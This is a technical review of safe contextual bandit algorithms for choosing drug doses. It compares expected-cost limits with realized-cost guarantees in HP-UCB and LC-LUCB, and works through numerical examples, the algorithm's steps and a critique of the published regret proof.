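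Randomization also lets the learner handle unrelated treatments, since it can try an unfamiliar drug with a small probability and otherwise use the safe one. For K separate treatments, a simplified version called OPB solves a small linear program in each round and needs to mix at most two treatments. Its regret is of order √(KT), times the same multiplier as before.

Chen (2024), in *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, objects to this kind of averaging in clinical trials, because alternating between an ineffective placebo and a harmful dose does no good even if the average risk is acceptable. Chen's learner is instead optimistic about cost as well as reward, so it tries actions that might be unsafe. Chen adds up every excess of expected cost over the limit without letting safe rounds offset unsafe ones. For separate treatments, both the regret and the total excess grow only logarithmically.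 However, some early patients receive doses whose expected cost exceeds the limit, which LC-LUCB avoids with high probability.

### Later improvements

Several later methods learn faster or cover more general problems. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) replaces the fixed factor k. The learner picks the target that looks best under optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, then scales it down until it passes the pessimistic cost test. The regret bound is still of order d√T, but in simulations the method did better than fixed widening when the limit was not very restrictive. For action sets of finitely many lines, a second algorithm reduces the bound to order √(dT), a tenfold improvement at d = 100. With a single drug, each patient's action set is one line, so the learner only has to decide whether to treat and at what dose.

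In *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025) study nonlinear costs. Earlier bounds for this case depended on the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep meeting new inputs on which the plausible cost functions disagree. Hu and colleagues prove regret of order √T without that term for a finite list of actions. They assume that any mixture of two possible cost functions is also a possible cost function, and that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution.

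In their clinical example, the cost is 1 if the patient has an adverse event and 0 otherwise. The limit therefore caps the probability of an adverse event, as a chance constraint would, but only on average over the learner's random choice of dose. As with OPLB, the dose drawn can carry a higher risk than the limit.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends this approach to reinforcement learning, with a limit on expected cost in every episode. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) adapts it to a quantum version of the bandit problem, where the learner repeats the safe action until it can certify that the safety gap is at least three times its current margin. Both still start from a known safe policy or action. Related work, including *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), instead requires the expected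 reward in each round to stay above a fixed share of a baseline policy's.

### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ′, LC-LUCB keeps the expected cost of every action it plays at or below τ, but it does not limit the spread of realized costs. The noise scale affects only the width of the confidence sets, so noisier costs make the learner raise the dose more slowly but do not change the dose it eventually reaches.

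In the running example, that dose is 0.5 whether κ is 0.05 or 0.5. If the noise is normal with standard deviation κ, about 16% of patients at this dose have a cost above 0.525 when κ is 0.05. When κ is 0.5, the same share have a cost above 0.75, one and a half times the limit.

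## The dose limit when noise grows with the dose

LC-LUCB ends up at the same dose however noisy the costs are. Under the rule of Dragazis and Pacchiano, noisier costs mean a lower dose. Write c(X) for the expected cost of a full dose in context X, which is ⟨X, μ⟩ in the linear version. The cost of a dose α is then

C = g(α) · (c(X) + ξ)

The mean cost, g(α)c(X), and the noise scale, g(α)κ, are both proportional to the known curve g, so a larger dose raises them in the same proportion. In the running example, raising the dose from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the mean cost from 0.1 to 0.5 and the noise scale from 0.05 to 0.25.

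Dragazis and Pacchiano motivate this model with robots, whose next position is harder to predict when they move fast, and with aggressive drug treatment, which can make a patient's response less predictable. To separate the noise from the problem of learning, we assume for now that the learner knows c(X). HP-UCB uses a pessimistic estimate of c(X) instead.

### From the tail bound to a safe interval

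For any dose above zero, the cost exceeds τ exactly when the noise ξ exceeds

τ/g(α) − c(X)

This difference is the room for noise. By the tail bound for sub-Gaussian noise, ξ stays below κ√(2 log(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The dose is therefore safe enough if the room for noise is at least that large. Multiplying by g(α) and rearranging gives the condition

g(α) · (c(X) + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ

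If m denotes the margin κ√(2 log(1/δ)), the condition becomes g(α)(c(X) + m) ≤ τ. A dose of zero always satisfies it because τ is positive.

The probability 1 − δ applies just before the outcome, given the earlier data, the patient's context and the chosen dose. (The paper's notation conditions on the history up to the end of the round, which already includes the cost, but the proof only makes sense with the history before the outcome.)

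Because g increases with the dose, the doses that satisfy the condition form an interval starting at zero. At its upper end,

g(α) = τ/(c(X) + m)

The interval extends to the full dose if this ratio is above 1, or if c(X) + m is zero or negative, which can happen when the drug tends to reduce the harm that the cost measures.

The ratio limits g(α), and the designer finds the allowed dose from the curve of g. For example, if g(α) were α², a limit of 0.199 on g(α) would allow a dose of up to 0.446. The expected reward depends on the dose only through g(α), so the shape of the curve changes the allowed dose but not the expected reward that the limit allows.

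### The limits in the running example

With κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the margin m is 0.5 × 3.035 = 1.517. The highest dose is 0.5/2.517, or about 0.199, which is about 60% lower than the 0.5 allowed under the expected-cost limit. Each unit of dose brings a reward of 1, so the expected reward per patient falls by the same percentage.

| Limit | Highest dose | Share of costs above τ if the noise is normal |
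|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 50% |
| Realized cost, δ = 0.01, exact normal quantile | 0.231 | 1% |
| Realized cost, δ = 0.01, tail bound | 0.199 | 0.12% |
| Realized cost, joint 1% over 1,000 rounds, tail bound | 0.147 | 0.00008% |

With normal noise, the expected-cost limit in the first row is equivalent to a chance constraint that allows violations up to half the time (δ = 0.5). *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023), a paper on controllers that plan several steps ahead under uncertainty, notes this equivalence. The tail bound is too loose to reproduce it. At δ = 0.5 the bound gives a dose of only 0.315, and its margin disappears only at δ = 1.

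Without knowing the shape of the noise, the designer relies on the tail bound, which rules out doses between 0.199 and 0.231. These doses would meet the 1% tolerance if the noise were normal. Optimization researchers call a condition like this a safe approximation: every choice that satisfies it is feasible, but it excludes some feasible choices. In *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that safe approximations gave objective values several percent worse than the best feasible solutions on a set of standard problems. Their own method generates many candidate solutions with different margins, checks each against a large number of simulated scenarios, and keeps the best one that passes. A designer who could simulate the noise in patients' costs could choose m the same way, and would arrive at a dose limit of about 0.231 if the noise were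 normal. But that requires a noise distribution to sample from, which Dragazis and Pacchiano assume the designer does not have.

The guarantee at dose 0.199 applies to each patient separately. With independent normal noise, the chance that at least one of 1,000 patients exceeds the threshold is still about 70%. A joint guarantee of 99%, using the union bound with the tolerance divided equally among the rounds, raises m to 2.399 and lowers the dose to 0.147. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, warn that it is usually hard to find a good division among different constraints, but here the rounds are alike, and an equal division loses almost nothing if the noise is independent. Nearly all of the remaining conservatism comes from the tail bound. With normal noise, the chance of any exceedance in 1,000 rounds at dose 0.147 is about 0.08%,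 far below the permitted 1%.

Tightening δ costs less than one might expect. The limit is 0.241 at δ = 0.1, 0.199 at δ = 0.01 and 0.175 at δ = 0.001. The noise scale matters much more. When neither limit reaches the full dose, the realized-cost limit on g(α) is the expected-cost limit multiplied by

c(X)/(c(X) + m)

At δ = 0.01, this factor is 0.87 if κ is 0.05 and 0.40 if κ is 0.5. It doesn't depend on τ, because doubling the threshold doubles both limits.

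### Why one lower threshold is not enough

In the running example, lowering the threshold of the expected-cost limit to 0.199 would give every patient the right dose, but only because all the patients are alike. The table below varies the expected cost of a full dose and keeps κ = 0.5, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The third column again assumes normal noise.

| c(X) | Highest dose, expected-cost limit | Share of costs above τ at that dose | Highest dose, realized-cost limit | Expected cost at that dose |
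|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 0.330 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.248 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 50% | 0.111 | 0.332 |

The patient in the first row has no expected harm at any dose, so an expected-cost limit allows the full dose no matter how low its threshold is. Yet 16% of such patients would have a cost above 0.5, because noise is greatest at the full dose. For the patient in the last row, a threshold of 0.199 would be too strict, because it would allow a dose of only 0.066 when 0.111 meets the 1% tolerance. A single lower threshold would therefore overdose some patients and underdose others.

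A lower threshold would be enough if the noise were proportional to the expected cost itself. Dumouchelle and colleagues use such a model, where each cost coefficient varies by a given percentage of its mean. The tightened constraint multiplies the expected cost by a fixed factor, which is the same as dividing the limit by that factor. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the noise is proportional to g(α) but not to c(X), so the right threshold on expected cost varies from patient to patient.

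### Noise of constant size

Suppose now that the noise has the same scale at every dose, as Pacchiano and colleagues assume:

C = g(α)c(X) + ξ

The same derivation gives

g(α)c(X) ≤ τ − κ√(2 log(1/δ))

This is an ordinary expected-cost limit with the threshold lowered by the same amount for every patient. With κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.197. A designer could obtain a realized-cost guarantee by running LC-LUCB with the lower threshold, without changing the algorithm.

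Dragazis and Pacchiano describe guarantees on expected cost as natural when the noise does not depend on the action, and argue that action-dependent noise makes them inadequate. The first claim is too generous to expected-cost limits, because symmetric noise of constant size also pushes half of all costs above the threshold when the expected cost is exactly at the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold by a constant amount can correct for noise of constant size, but if the scale of the noise depends on the dose, the correction must too. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, they argued for limiting realized cost on the grounds that some applications need near-certainty, and did not mention action-dependent noise. That argument applies to both kinds of noise.

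Constant noise is harder to handle in one respect, because it doesn't disappear at a dose of zero. If κ is above 0.165 in this example, the lowered threshold is negative, and no dose, not even zero, satisfies the condition when c(X) is zero or positive. With dose-scaled noise, some positive dose always qualifies, because lowering the dose can make both the mean and the spread as small as needed.

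Chance-constrained programming, the branch of optimization that deals with such constraints, has long treated the two cases separately. *A generalisation of the chance-constrained Charnes-Cooper approach* (Díaz-García and Caro-Lopera, 2025) distinguishes random coefficients from a random right-hand side. When noise scales with the dose, the cost per unit of g(α) is a random coefficient. Constant noise can be moved to the right-hand side, since g(α)c(X) + ξ ≤ τ is the same as g(α)c(X) ≤ τ − ξ, which compares an expected cost with a random limit.

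Geng and Xie date the first chance-constrained program to 1958 and give a formula for normal noise that covers both cases. Applied to a dose, with independent constant noise of scale s₀ and dose-scaled noise of scale s₁, it becomes

g(α)c(X) + z√(s₀² + s₁²g(α)²) ≤ τ

Here z is the normal quantile for the chosen tolerance, 2.33 for δ = 0.01. Setting s₀ to zero gives the dose-scaled rule with an exact quantile, and setting s₁ to zero gives the lowered threshold. With both kinds of noise, the correction is neither a fixed subtraction from the threshold nor a fixed addition to c(X). Adding constant noise of scale 0.1 to the running example lowers the exact normal limit from 0.231 to 0.184. This adjustment is appropriate only if the constant noise is real variation in harm, such as symptoms that patients would have had without the drug, and not test error.

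### Is it an expected-cost limit after all?

A single lower threshold cannot reproduce the realized-cost rule, but a different cost function can. Suppose the designer knows κ and defines an inflated cost

C′ = C + g(α)m

Both g and m are known once the learner has chosen a dose, so it can calculate C′ from the recorded cost after every round. The mean of C′ is g(α)(c(X) + m). Requiring this mean to be at most τ gives the same condition that Dragazis and Pacchiano derive. In the running example, C′ has a mean of 2.517 per unit of dose, so an ordinary expected-cost limit of 0.5 on C′ caps the dose at 0.199.

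The inflated cost is also still linear. The designer can add an entry equal to 1 to every context and a corresponding entry m to the weights μ. The learner doesn't have to estimate m, because the designer knows it. A dose of zero is the known safe action, the doses for one patient form a line starting from zero, and the noise in C′ is the same as the noise in C, with a scale of at most κ. So LC-LUCB could enforce the new limit if it received C′ instead of C, provided that expected rewards and inflated costs lie between 0 and 1, as Pacchiano and colleagues assume. A change of units can ensure the upper bound. LC-LUCB would learn more slowly than HP-UCB because it doesn't divide outcomes by g(α). HP-UCB can do this because it knows the dose-response curve, an advantage unrelated to the choice between expected and realized cost.

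Dragazis and Pacchiano anticipate something like this objection. They call the difference from expected-cost limits "conceptual rather than merely algebraic", because their limit applies to the realized cost and δ sets how often that cost may exceed it. They add that the requirement meaningfully constrains the decision because the dose controls the size of the fluctuations as well as the mean.

The guarantee depends on how the inflation factor m is derived. The value m = 1.517 comes from the noise scale, the tolerance and the tail bound, and only this derivation supports the statement that at most 1% of patients at the limit will exceed 0.5. An algorithm for expected costs would accept any factor, but a designer who doubled every cost as a precaution would get a lower dose with no stated probability of failure. The derivation also explains why the same m applies to every patient, although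 the resulting limit on expected cost differs between them.

But the objection is mathematically correct, and the conversion is old. According to Díaz-García and Caro-Lopera, Charnes and Cooper had already proposed equivalent deterministic problems for normal random coefficients with known means and covariances. When κ is known, learning under the realized-cost rule is no harder than learning under an expected-cost limit, since the rule only adds a number that the designer has already calculated. Better algorithms for expected-cost limits can therefore often be used for realized costs too, with C′ as their input.

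The reduction breaks down when the learner doesn't know the noise scale, because it then can't calculate C′. An earlier bandit model has this difficulty. Hsieh, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Stay With Me*, studied users who leave for good as soon as a single outcome falls below a satisfaction level that they have disclosed in advance. Both the mean and the variance of the outcome depend on the user and the action, through two separate sets of unknown weights. With normal noise, the probability that a user leaves after an action is

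Φ((satisfaction level − mean)/standard deviation)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the satisfaction level is 0 and the mean outcome is 1, this probability is 2.3% for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 16% for a standard deviation of 1. Two actions with the same mean can therefore carry very different risks, and no known constant corrects for the difference. The algorithm of Hsieh and colleagues has to learn the variance as well, which it does by regression on the squared errors of its predictions. Its aim is to keep each user for as long as possible, so it tries to make the risk of a bad outcome as small as it can instead of capping it at a fixed δ.

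## The High-Probability Constrained UCB algorithm, step by step

The dose limit derived above depends on the true value of c(X), the expected cost of a full dose for the current patient. HP-UCB has to estimate c(X), so it uses the highest plausible value. It also estimates the benefit to decide whether to treat the patient.

### One round

At the start of a round, the learner has the records of all earlier patients who received some of the drug. Let n be the number of these informative rounds. The learner leaves out patients who received a dose of zero, because in this model their reward and cost are zero whatever the weights are. Dragazis and Pacchiano then have it do the following:

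1. Divide each recorded reward and cost by g(α), where α is the dose that produced it. The results are ⟨X, θ⟩ + η and ⟨X, μ⟩ + ξ, which no longer depend on the dose.
2. Fit both sets of weights to the divided data by ridge regression. With V = λI + ΣXXᵀ, the estimates are θ̂ = V⁻¹Σ(R/g(α))X and μ̂ = V⁻¹Σ(C/g(α))X, where the sums run over the informative rounds.
3. Build a confidence ellipsoid around each estimate. The width for cost is β = κ√(d log((1 + nκ₄²/λ)/δ′)) + κ₃√λ. Here κ₃ is a known upper bound on the length of θ and μ, and κ₄ is one on the length of any context. The width for reward, βᵣ, has the same form but uses the noise scale of the reward.
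4. Compute the highest plausible reward and cost of a full dose for the new patient: r̃ = ⟨X, θ̂⟩ + βᵣ√(XᵀV⁻¹X) and c̃ = ⟨X, μ̂⟩ + β√(XᵀV⁻¹X).
5. Find the largest safe dose from g(α) = min{1, τ/(c̃ + m)}, where m = κ√(2 log(1/δ)) is the noise margin. If c̃ + m is zero or negative, the full dose is safe.
6. Give that dose if r̃ is positive and a dose of zero otherwise, then record the outcome.

Step 4 finds the weights in the ellipsoid that maximize this patient's cost. The solution is the point on the ellipsoid's boundary reached by moving from μ̂ in the direction V⁻¹X. It has a closed form, so the learner needs no numerical solver. Most of the computing time goes into factorizing V, which takes on the order of d³ operations.

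The dose is safe whenever the cost ellipsoid contains the true μ, because c̃ is then at least c(X), so the computed limit is no higher than the true one. The argument holds however patients arrive, even if an adversary picks them.

Step 6 always chooses a dose of either zero or the limit. Cost restricts the dose but does not reduce the reward, so two patients with the same cost estimates receive the same dose even if one has an optimistic reward of 0.01 and the other has an optimistic reward of 1.

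HP-UCB also does not need the widened reward margin that LC-LUCB uses to compensate for the chance that pessimism about cost excludes the best safe action. HP-UCB's cautious limit can exclude the best dose too, but its model has only one drug, and a lower dose of that drug is just as informative as the best dose. The cost estimate therefore keeps improving, and the limit approaches the true one.

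### The first dose

The first patient arrives before there are any data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨X, μ⟩ cannot exceed κ₃κ₄, so the learner uses this bound as the pessimistic cost:

g(α₁) = min{1, τ/(m + κ₃κ₄)}

In the running example, let κ₃ = 1.5, κ₄ = 1, λ = 1 and δ = δ′ = 0.01. The first dose is then 0.5/(1.517 + 1.5), or about 0.166. The learner gives it without considering the reward, about which it knows nothing yet. (One formula in the paper's text has κ₃κ₄ inside the square root of m, unlike the pseudocode. That version gives a dose of 0.306, at which about 10% of costs would exceed the threshold if the noise were normal.)

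The bound κ₃ is prior knowledge about safety, because it is an upper limit on the average harm of a full dose. A designer who set it to 0.5 would start at a dose of 0.248, above the true limit of 0.199. The confidence ellipsoids would also be too narrow, since their width depends on κ₃.

### The limit as data accumulate

The table shows the limit in the running example, where all patients are alike and the true expected cost of a full dose is 1. The estimate of that cost is fixed at 1 throughout to isolate the effect of the margins.

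| Informative rounds | Margin for estimation error | Pessimistic cost c̃ | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, prior bound only | 1.5 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 2.87 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.177 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.191 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.196 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 0.199 |

Suppose the 101st patient receives the dose of 0.177 and has a cost of 0.25. Dividing the cost by the dose gives 1.41, so this patient's noise was 0.41. The estimate rises from 1 to 1.004, and the margin narrows slightly. These changes nearly cancel, so the limit for the next patient falls only from 0.1774 to 0.1773.

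Knowing the expected cost raises the limit to only 20% above the first dose. Under an expected-cost limit, the same calculation without m would start at 0.333 and end at 0.5, a gain of 50%. Data raise the limit less under the realized-cost rule because most of the caution comes from the noise margin of 1.517, which never shrinks. After 100 rounds, the noise margin is already five times the margin for estimation error.

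The limit drops after the first patient, even though the learner has more information, because HP-UCB uses the prior bound of 1.5 only for that patient. Afterwards it relies on the ellipsoid alone, which at first includes costs that the prior bound rules out. In the table, the limit passes the first dose again only after 34 informative rounds.

The same thing can happen much later, when a new type of patient arrives. Suppose that contexts have two entries and that the first 100 patients all had the context (1, 0). The data contain nothing about a patient with the context (0, 1), and the learner would give this patient at most 0.097, which is less than the 0.166 that the first patient received without any data.

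A simple fix is to cap c̃ at κ₃κ₄ in every round. The model assumes that the expected cost never exceeds this value, so the cap would not weaken the safety guarantee. It would also keep every patient's limit at or above the first dose.

The simplified formula for β also gives a width that is slightly too small when contexts have a single entry, as in the running example. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues first prove a more exact width, which uses the determinant of V. Using it would lower the limit after 100 rounds from 0.177 to 0.175. With two or more entries, the simplified width is larger than the exact one.

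### Two probabilities of error

The violation probability δ applies to each round separately, and the estimation error probability δ′ applies to the whole run. They affect the dose in different ways, because δ sets the noise margin m and δ′ only sets the width of the ellipsoids:

| Setting | Limit after 100 rounds | Limit with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.01, δ′ = 0.01 | 0.177 | 0.199 |
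| δ = 0.01, δ′ = 0.001 | 0.176 | 0.199 |
| δ = 0.001, δ′ = 0.01 | 0.158 | 0.175 |

A designer can therefore choose a very small δ′ at little cost in dose.

Dragazis and Pacchiano show that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ′, none of three failures occurs: the reward ellipsoid misses θ, the cost ellipsoid misses μ, or the computed set includes an unsafe dose. Their proof shows that the third failure cannot happen without the second, so the probability is at least 1 − 2δ′. Safety doesn't depend on the reward ellipsoid, so it holds with probability at least 1 − δ′.

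If the reward ellipsoid misses θ, the learner can withhold a treatment that works. Suppose the drug helps a certain type of patient, but unlucky outcomes make the optimistic reward negative. The learner then gives these patients zero doses, which produce no new data. The width β grows with the number of informative rounds, not with time, so waiting alone does not lead the learner to try the drug on them again. Only data from patients with overlapping contexts can correct the mistake.

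### Costs that are not linear in the context

The non-linear version replaces ⟨X, θ⟩ and ⟨X, μ⟩ with unknown functions θ(X) and μ(X). The learner knows a class of candidate functions for each, such as a set of possible risk formulas, and all candidates take values between −1 and 1. The learner divides by g(α) as before, but least squares now picks the candidate that best fits the divided data.

The confidence set for cost contains every candidate f that stays close to the best fit μ̂ on the patients treated so far:

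Σ(f(X) − μ̂(X))² ≤ ρ

For a finite class F, the paper uses ρ = 8κ² log(|F|/δ′). The pessimistic cost is the highest value that any function in the confidence set takes at the new patient's context, and the optimistic reward is the corresponding maximum for reward. Steps 5 and 6 do not change.

With 1,000 candidates, κ = 0.5 and δ′ = 0.01, ρ is about 23. After 100 patients with the same context, every remaining candidate lies within √(23/100) = 0.48 of the best fit there, compared with a margin of 0.30 in the linear version. Increasing the number of candidates to a million raises the 0.48 only to 0.61, because ρ grows with the logarithm of that number.

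The first dose satisfies g(α₁) = min{1, τ/(m + 1)}, since no candidate can exceed 1. In the running example, g(α₁) = 0.199, and the first patient would already receive the highest safe dose because the true expected cost happens to equal the largest value the model permits.

The maximum in step 4 has no general closed form. The learner can check each candidate if the list is short, but the search may be hard for a rich class such as neural networks. The regret bound depends on the eluder dimension of the two classes.

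### A dose of zero must cost nothing

*Learning When Not to Learn*, a 2025 paper on bandits that can abstain from acting, sorts earlier methods by the extra assumption that lets them avoid trying catastrophic actions. It describes a growing body of work that assumes a safe fallback action. To obtain zero violations, these methods generally also assume that the fallback satisfies the constraint by a known amount and that the size of any violation is bounded.

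HP-UCB's fallback is a dose of zero, which satisfies the limit with a margin of τ. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that Safe-LTS also uses the zero vector, with a known cost of zero, as its known safe action. For its first round, Safe-LTS also requires all actions within a certain distance of zero to be available, where the distance is τ divided by the bound on the weights. HP-UCB's first dose comes from the same kind of region, made smaller by the noise margin.

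Recorded harm is often well above zero even when the dose is zero. Haas, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials*, analysed reports on 45,380 participants. After the first injection, 35% of placebo recipients reported symptoms such as headache or fatigue. Serious events also occur without the drug. Sharma, Pallua and Schirmer (2022) reviewed 101 trials in *Placebo-Related Adverse Events in Rheumatoid Arthritis*. The median share of placebo patients with a serious adverse event was between 2.5% and 8.6%, depending on their other medication, compared with 5.9% of treated patients.

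Suppose every patient in the running example has a background harm of 0.1 that the drug does not cause. At a dose of 0.166, dividing the recorded cost by the dose adds 0.6 to the result, so the learner overestimates the drug's cost per unit. The overestimate eventually lowers the dose to 0.159, which happens to be the correct limit for the total harm. But the first dose of 0.166 is too high because it does not account for the background harm. HP-UCB leaves out the untreated patients, whose records would reveal that harm directly.

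### Errors that do not shrink with the dose

Background harm that varies between patients and a measuring device with a fixed error are more serious problems, because dividing by the dose in step 1 magnifies both. A fixed error of scale 0.1 adds an error of scale 0.6 to the divided reading at a dose of 0.166, and of scale 10 at a dose of 0.01. No single value of κ covers every dose, and an ellipsoid based on κ = 0.5 is too narrow, so the guarantee attached to δ′ no longer holds.

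Fixed errors are common in drug measurement. Simon and von Fabeck (2026), in *Residual Error Coding in NONMEM Can Mislead Diagnostic Residuals*, describe three standard models for errors in measured drug concentrations, in which the error is fixed, proportional to the concentration, or a combination of the two. They simulate the combination with a proportional error of 15% and a fixed error of 0.5 mg/L. At a concentration of 1 mg/L, the proportional part is 0.15 mg/L, so the fixed part dominates.

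Two malaria studies used the combined model on real patients. *Population pharmacokinetics of fosmidomycin and clindamycin in combination with artesunate* tested all three models and found that the combined one fitted best. *Population Pharmacokinetics of the Antimalarial Amodiaquine* pooled data from laboratories whose assays differed in the lowest concentration they could quantify, and increased the fixed error for each study by 20% of that concentration. Both studies measured drug levels, not harm, but laboratory tests for toxicity can have the same kind of error.

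Statisticians usually handle unequal noise by giving noisier observations less weight. *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (Kirschner and Krause, 2018) adapts this to bandits by dividing each observation and its features by that observation's noise scale, and shows that the usual confidence ellipsoid remains valid. In HP-UCB's model the features are g(α)X and the noise scale is g(α)κ, so the division leaves X/κ. HP-UCB's rescaling is therefore a special case of weighted least squares in which every observation ends up with the same weight.

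With an independent fixed error of scale s₀, the noise scale becomes √(s₀² + κ²g(α)²). The information in one observation is then proportional to

g(α)²/(s₀² + κ²g(α)²)

For s₀ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, a dose of 0.166 provides 42% as much information as a full dose, and a dose of 0.01 provides about 0.25% as much. HP-UCB gives all three doses equal weight. A designer who knows s₀ could replace step 1 with the weighted version and leave the rest of the learning procedure unchanged. The noise margin would need a separate adjustment if part of the fixed error is real variation in harm.

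### The curve and the noise scale must be known

Dragazis and Pacchiano use one curve g for both reward and cost, but they note that separate curves would add no theoretical difficulty. The stricter requirement is that the designer must know the cost curve. Suppose the designer assumes that g(α) = α, but harm really follows √α, so a tenth of the full dose causes about a third of the full harm. The learner's data partly correct this mistake by raising the estimated cost per unit of dose, but the noise margin does not adjust because it depends only on κ and δ. With the other values of the running example, the dose settles at about 0.11, where 16% of costs exceed the threshold if the noise is normal, instead of the 1% the designer asked for.

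The algorithm uses the noise scale κ twice, in the width of the ellipsoid and in the noise margin. If the true scale is 0.5 but the designer sets κ to 1 to be careful, the limit never rises above 0.124, however many patients the learner treats. If the designer sets κ to 0.25, the limit approaches 0.284, and about 6% of costs exceed the threshold under normal noise.

When κ is unknown, Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest using an upper bound or the confidence intervals from Jun and Kim's *Noise-Adaptive Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Application to Bayesian Optimization* (2024). Jun and Kim's method starts from a known upper bound σ₀ on the noise scale and produces a narrower ellipsoid if the actual scale σ is smaller. The ellipsoid's width grows like √(dσ² + σ₀²), while the standard width grows like √d·σ₀. This speeds up learning, especially when contexts have many entries, but it doesn't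 provide a smaller κ for the noise margin. In the example with κ entered as 1, the limit would still stop at 0.124.

### One dose at a time

The single dose is what keeps the algorithm simple, because the safe doses form an interval and the learner only needs its upper end. With two drugs given together, one cost reading would combine the effects of both:

C = g₁(α₁)(⟨X, μ₁⟩ + ξ₁) + g₂(α₂)(⟨X, μ₂⟩ + ξ₂)

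Step 1 fails because there is no single number to divide by. Many pairs of doses would lie exactly at the limit, and the learner would have to choose among them. Pessimism about an unfamiliar drug could then keep the learner away from the better drug, as can happen in LC-LUCB without the wider reward margin.

The safe combinations would also depend on how the two noise terms are related. Suppose each drug has the cost of the running example. If the noise terms are independent, splitting the treatment equally between the drugs lets some of the noise cancel, which raises the highest safe total dose from 0.199 to 0.241. This maximum stays at 0.199 if the same noise term affects both drugs.

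## Regret and measured violations

HP-UCB loses reward in two ways while it learns. It treats some patients whom the drug does not help, because its estimate of their benefit is optimistic. It also gives many patients less than the safe limit, because its estimate of their harm is pessimistic. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that these losses together grow no faster than d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their definition of regret excludes the reward lost to the safety rule itself, which is far larger in the running example.

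### Splitting the regret

Let α° again be the best safe dose when θ and μ are known, and α the dose that HP-UCB gives. The proof adds an intermediate dose α′, which HP-UCB would give if it knew μ but still had to estimate θ. The regret of one round is then

[g(α°) − g(α′)] · ⟨X, θ⟩ + [g(α′) − g(α)] · ⟨X, θ⟩

The left-hand term comes from uncertainty about the reward. If the drug helps the patient and the reward ellipsoid contains θ, the optimistic benefit r̃ is also positive. Both α° and α′ then equal the true limit, and the term is zero. If the drug harms the patient on average, α° is zero, but HP-UCB still gives the drug whenever r̃ is positive. By the standard optimism argument, the reward it loses is smaller than the gap between r̃ and the true benefit, and that gap is at most 2βᵣ√(XᵀV⁻¹X).

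The right-hand term is the reward lost because the dose is too low. The true limit on g(α) is τ/(c(X) + m), and HP-UCB uses τ/(c̃ + m). If both are below 1, they differ by

τ(c̃ − c(X)) / [(c(X) + m)(c̃ + m)]

Each factor in the denominator is then larger than τ, so the lost dose, measured on the scale of g, is less than (c̃ − c(X))/τ. The same inequality holds if the true limit is the full dose. The benefit of a full dose is at most κ₃κ₄, so the lost reward is at most κ₃κ₄/τ times the error in the cost estimate. If the drug harms the patient, a lower dose helps, so the term adds no regret.

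This step is very loose in the running example. After 100 rounds, the pessimistic cost is 1.30 and the true cost is 1, so the inequality allows a lost dose of up to 0.60. The actual loss is only 0.021, because the factors in the denominator are about 2.5 and 2.8, not 0.5.

### Adding up the errors

Both losses are now at most a constant times β√(XᵀV⁻¹X), and the elliptic potential lemma bounds the sum of the square-root factors. When a treated patient with context X enters the data, the determinant of V grows by the factor 1 + XᵀV⁻¹X. After n treated patients, the determinant can be at most (λ + nκ₄²/d)ᵈ, because each patient adds no more than κ₄² to the sum of V's eigenvalues. Taking logarithms gives

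Σ log(1 + XᵀV⁻¹X) ≤ d log(1 + nκ₄²/(dλ))

For x between 0 and 1, x is at most 2 log(1 + x). If λ is at least κ₄², every XᵀV⁻¹X lies in that range, and their sum is at most twice the right-hand side. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

Σ √(XᵀV⁻¹X) ≤ √(2dn log(1 + nκ₄²/(dλ)))

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove the lemma either for a large enough λ or with each term capped at 1. Dragazis and Pacchiano state it for λ between 0 and 1, without the cap or the factor of 2, and this version is false. With λ = 0.01, a single patient with X = 1 contributes 100 to the sum of squares, while their formula gives an upper bound of 0.69. For a fixed λ, the mistake affects only constants, because the loss in any one round is bounded.

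The lemma covers only treated patients, since a dose of zero adds nothing to V. If 1,000 untreated patients in a row have the same context, √(XᵀV⁻¹X) is the same for all of them, and including them would make the sum grow in proportion to their number. But these rounds have no regret while the reward ellipsoid contains θ. HP-UCB withholds the drug only when r̃ is zero or negative, in which case the true benefit is also zero or negative and the best dose is zero. The published proof sums over all T rounds, which the lemma doesn't justify, but dropping the untreated patients from the sum repairs the proof.

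The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, regret is at most of order

(1 + κ₃κ₄/τ) · β · √(dT log(1 + Tκ₄²/d))

where β is the larger of the two ellipsoid widths at the end of the run. Since β is about √(d log T), this is of order (1 + κ₃κ₄/τ)d√T, ignoring logarithms. LC-LUCB's bound has the same form when its safe action is zero, with a multiplier of 1 + 1/τ.

### How informative the bound is

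With the constants in the proof and equal noise scales for reward and cost, the regret bound for the running example is about 8,300 after 10,000 rounds. The best policy under the realized-cost rule has a total reward of only 1,986 over those rounds, so the bound would hold even for a learner that never treated anyone. The bound becomes smaller than that policy's total reward only after more than 250,000 rounds.

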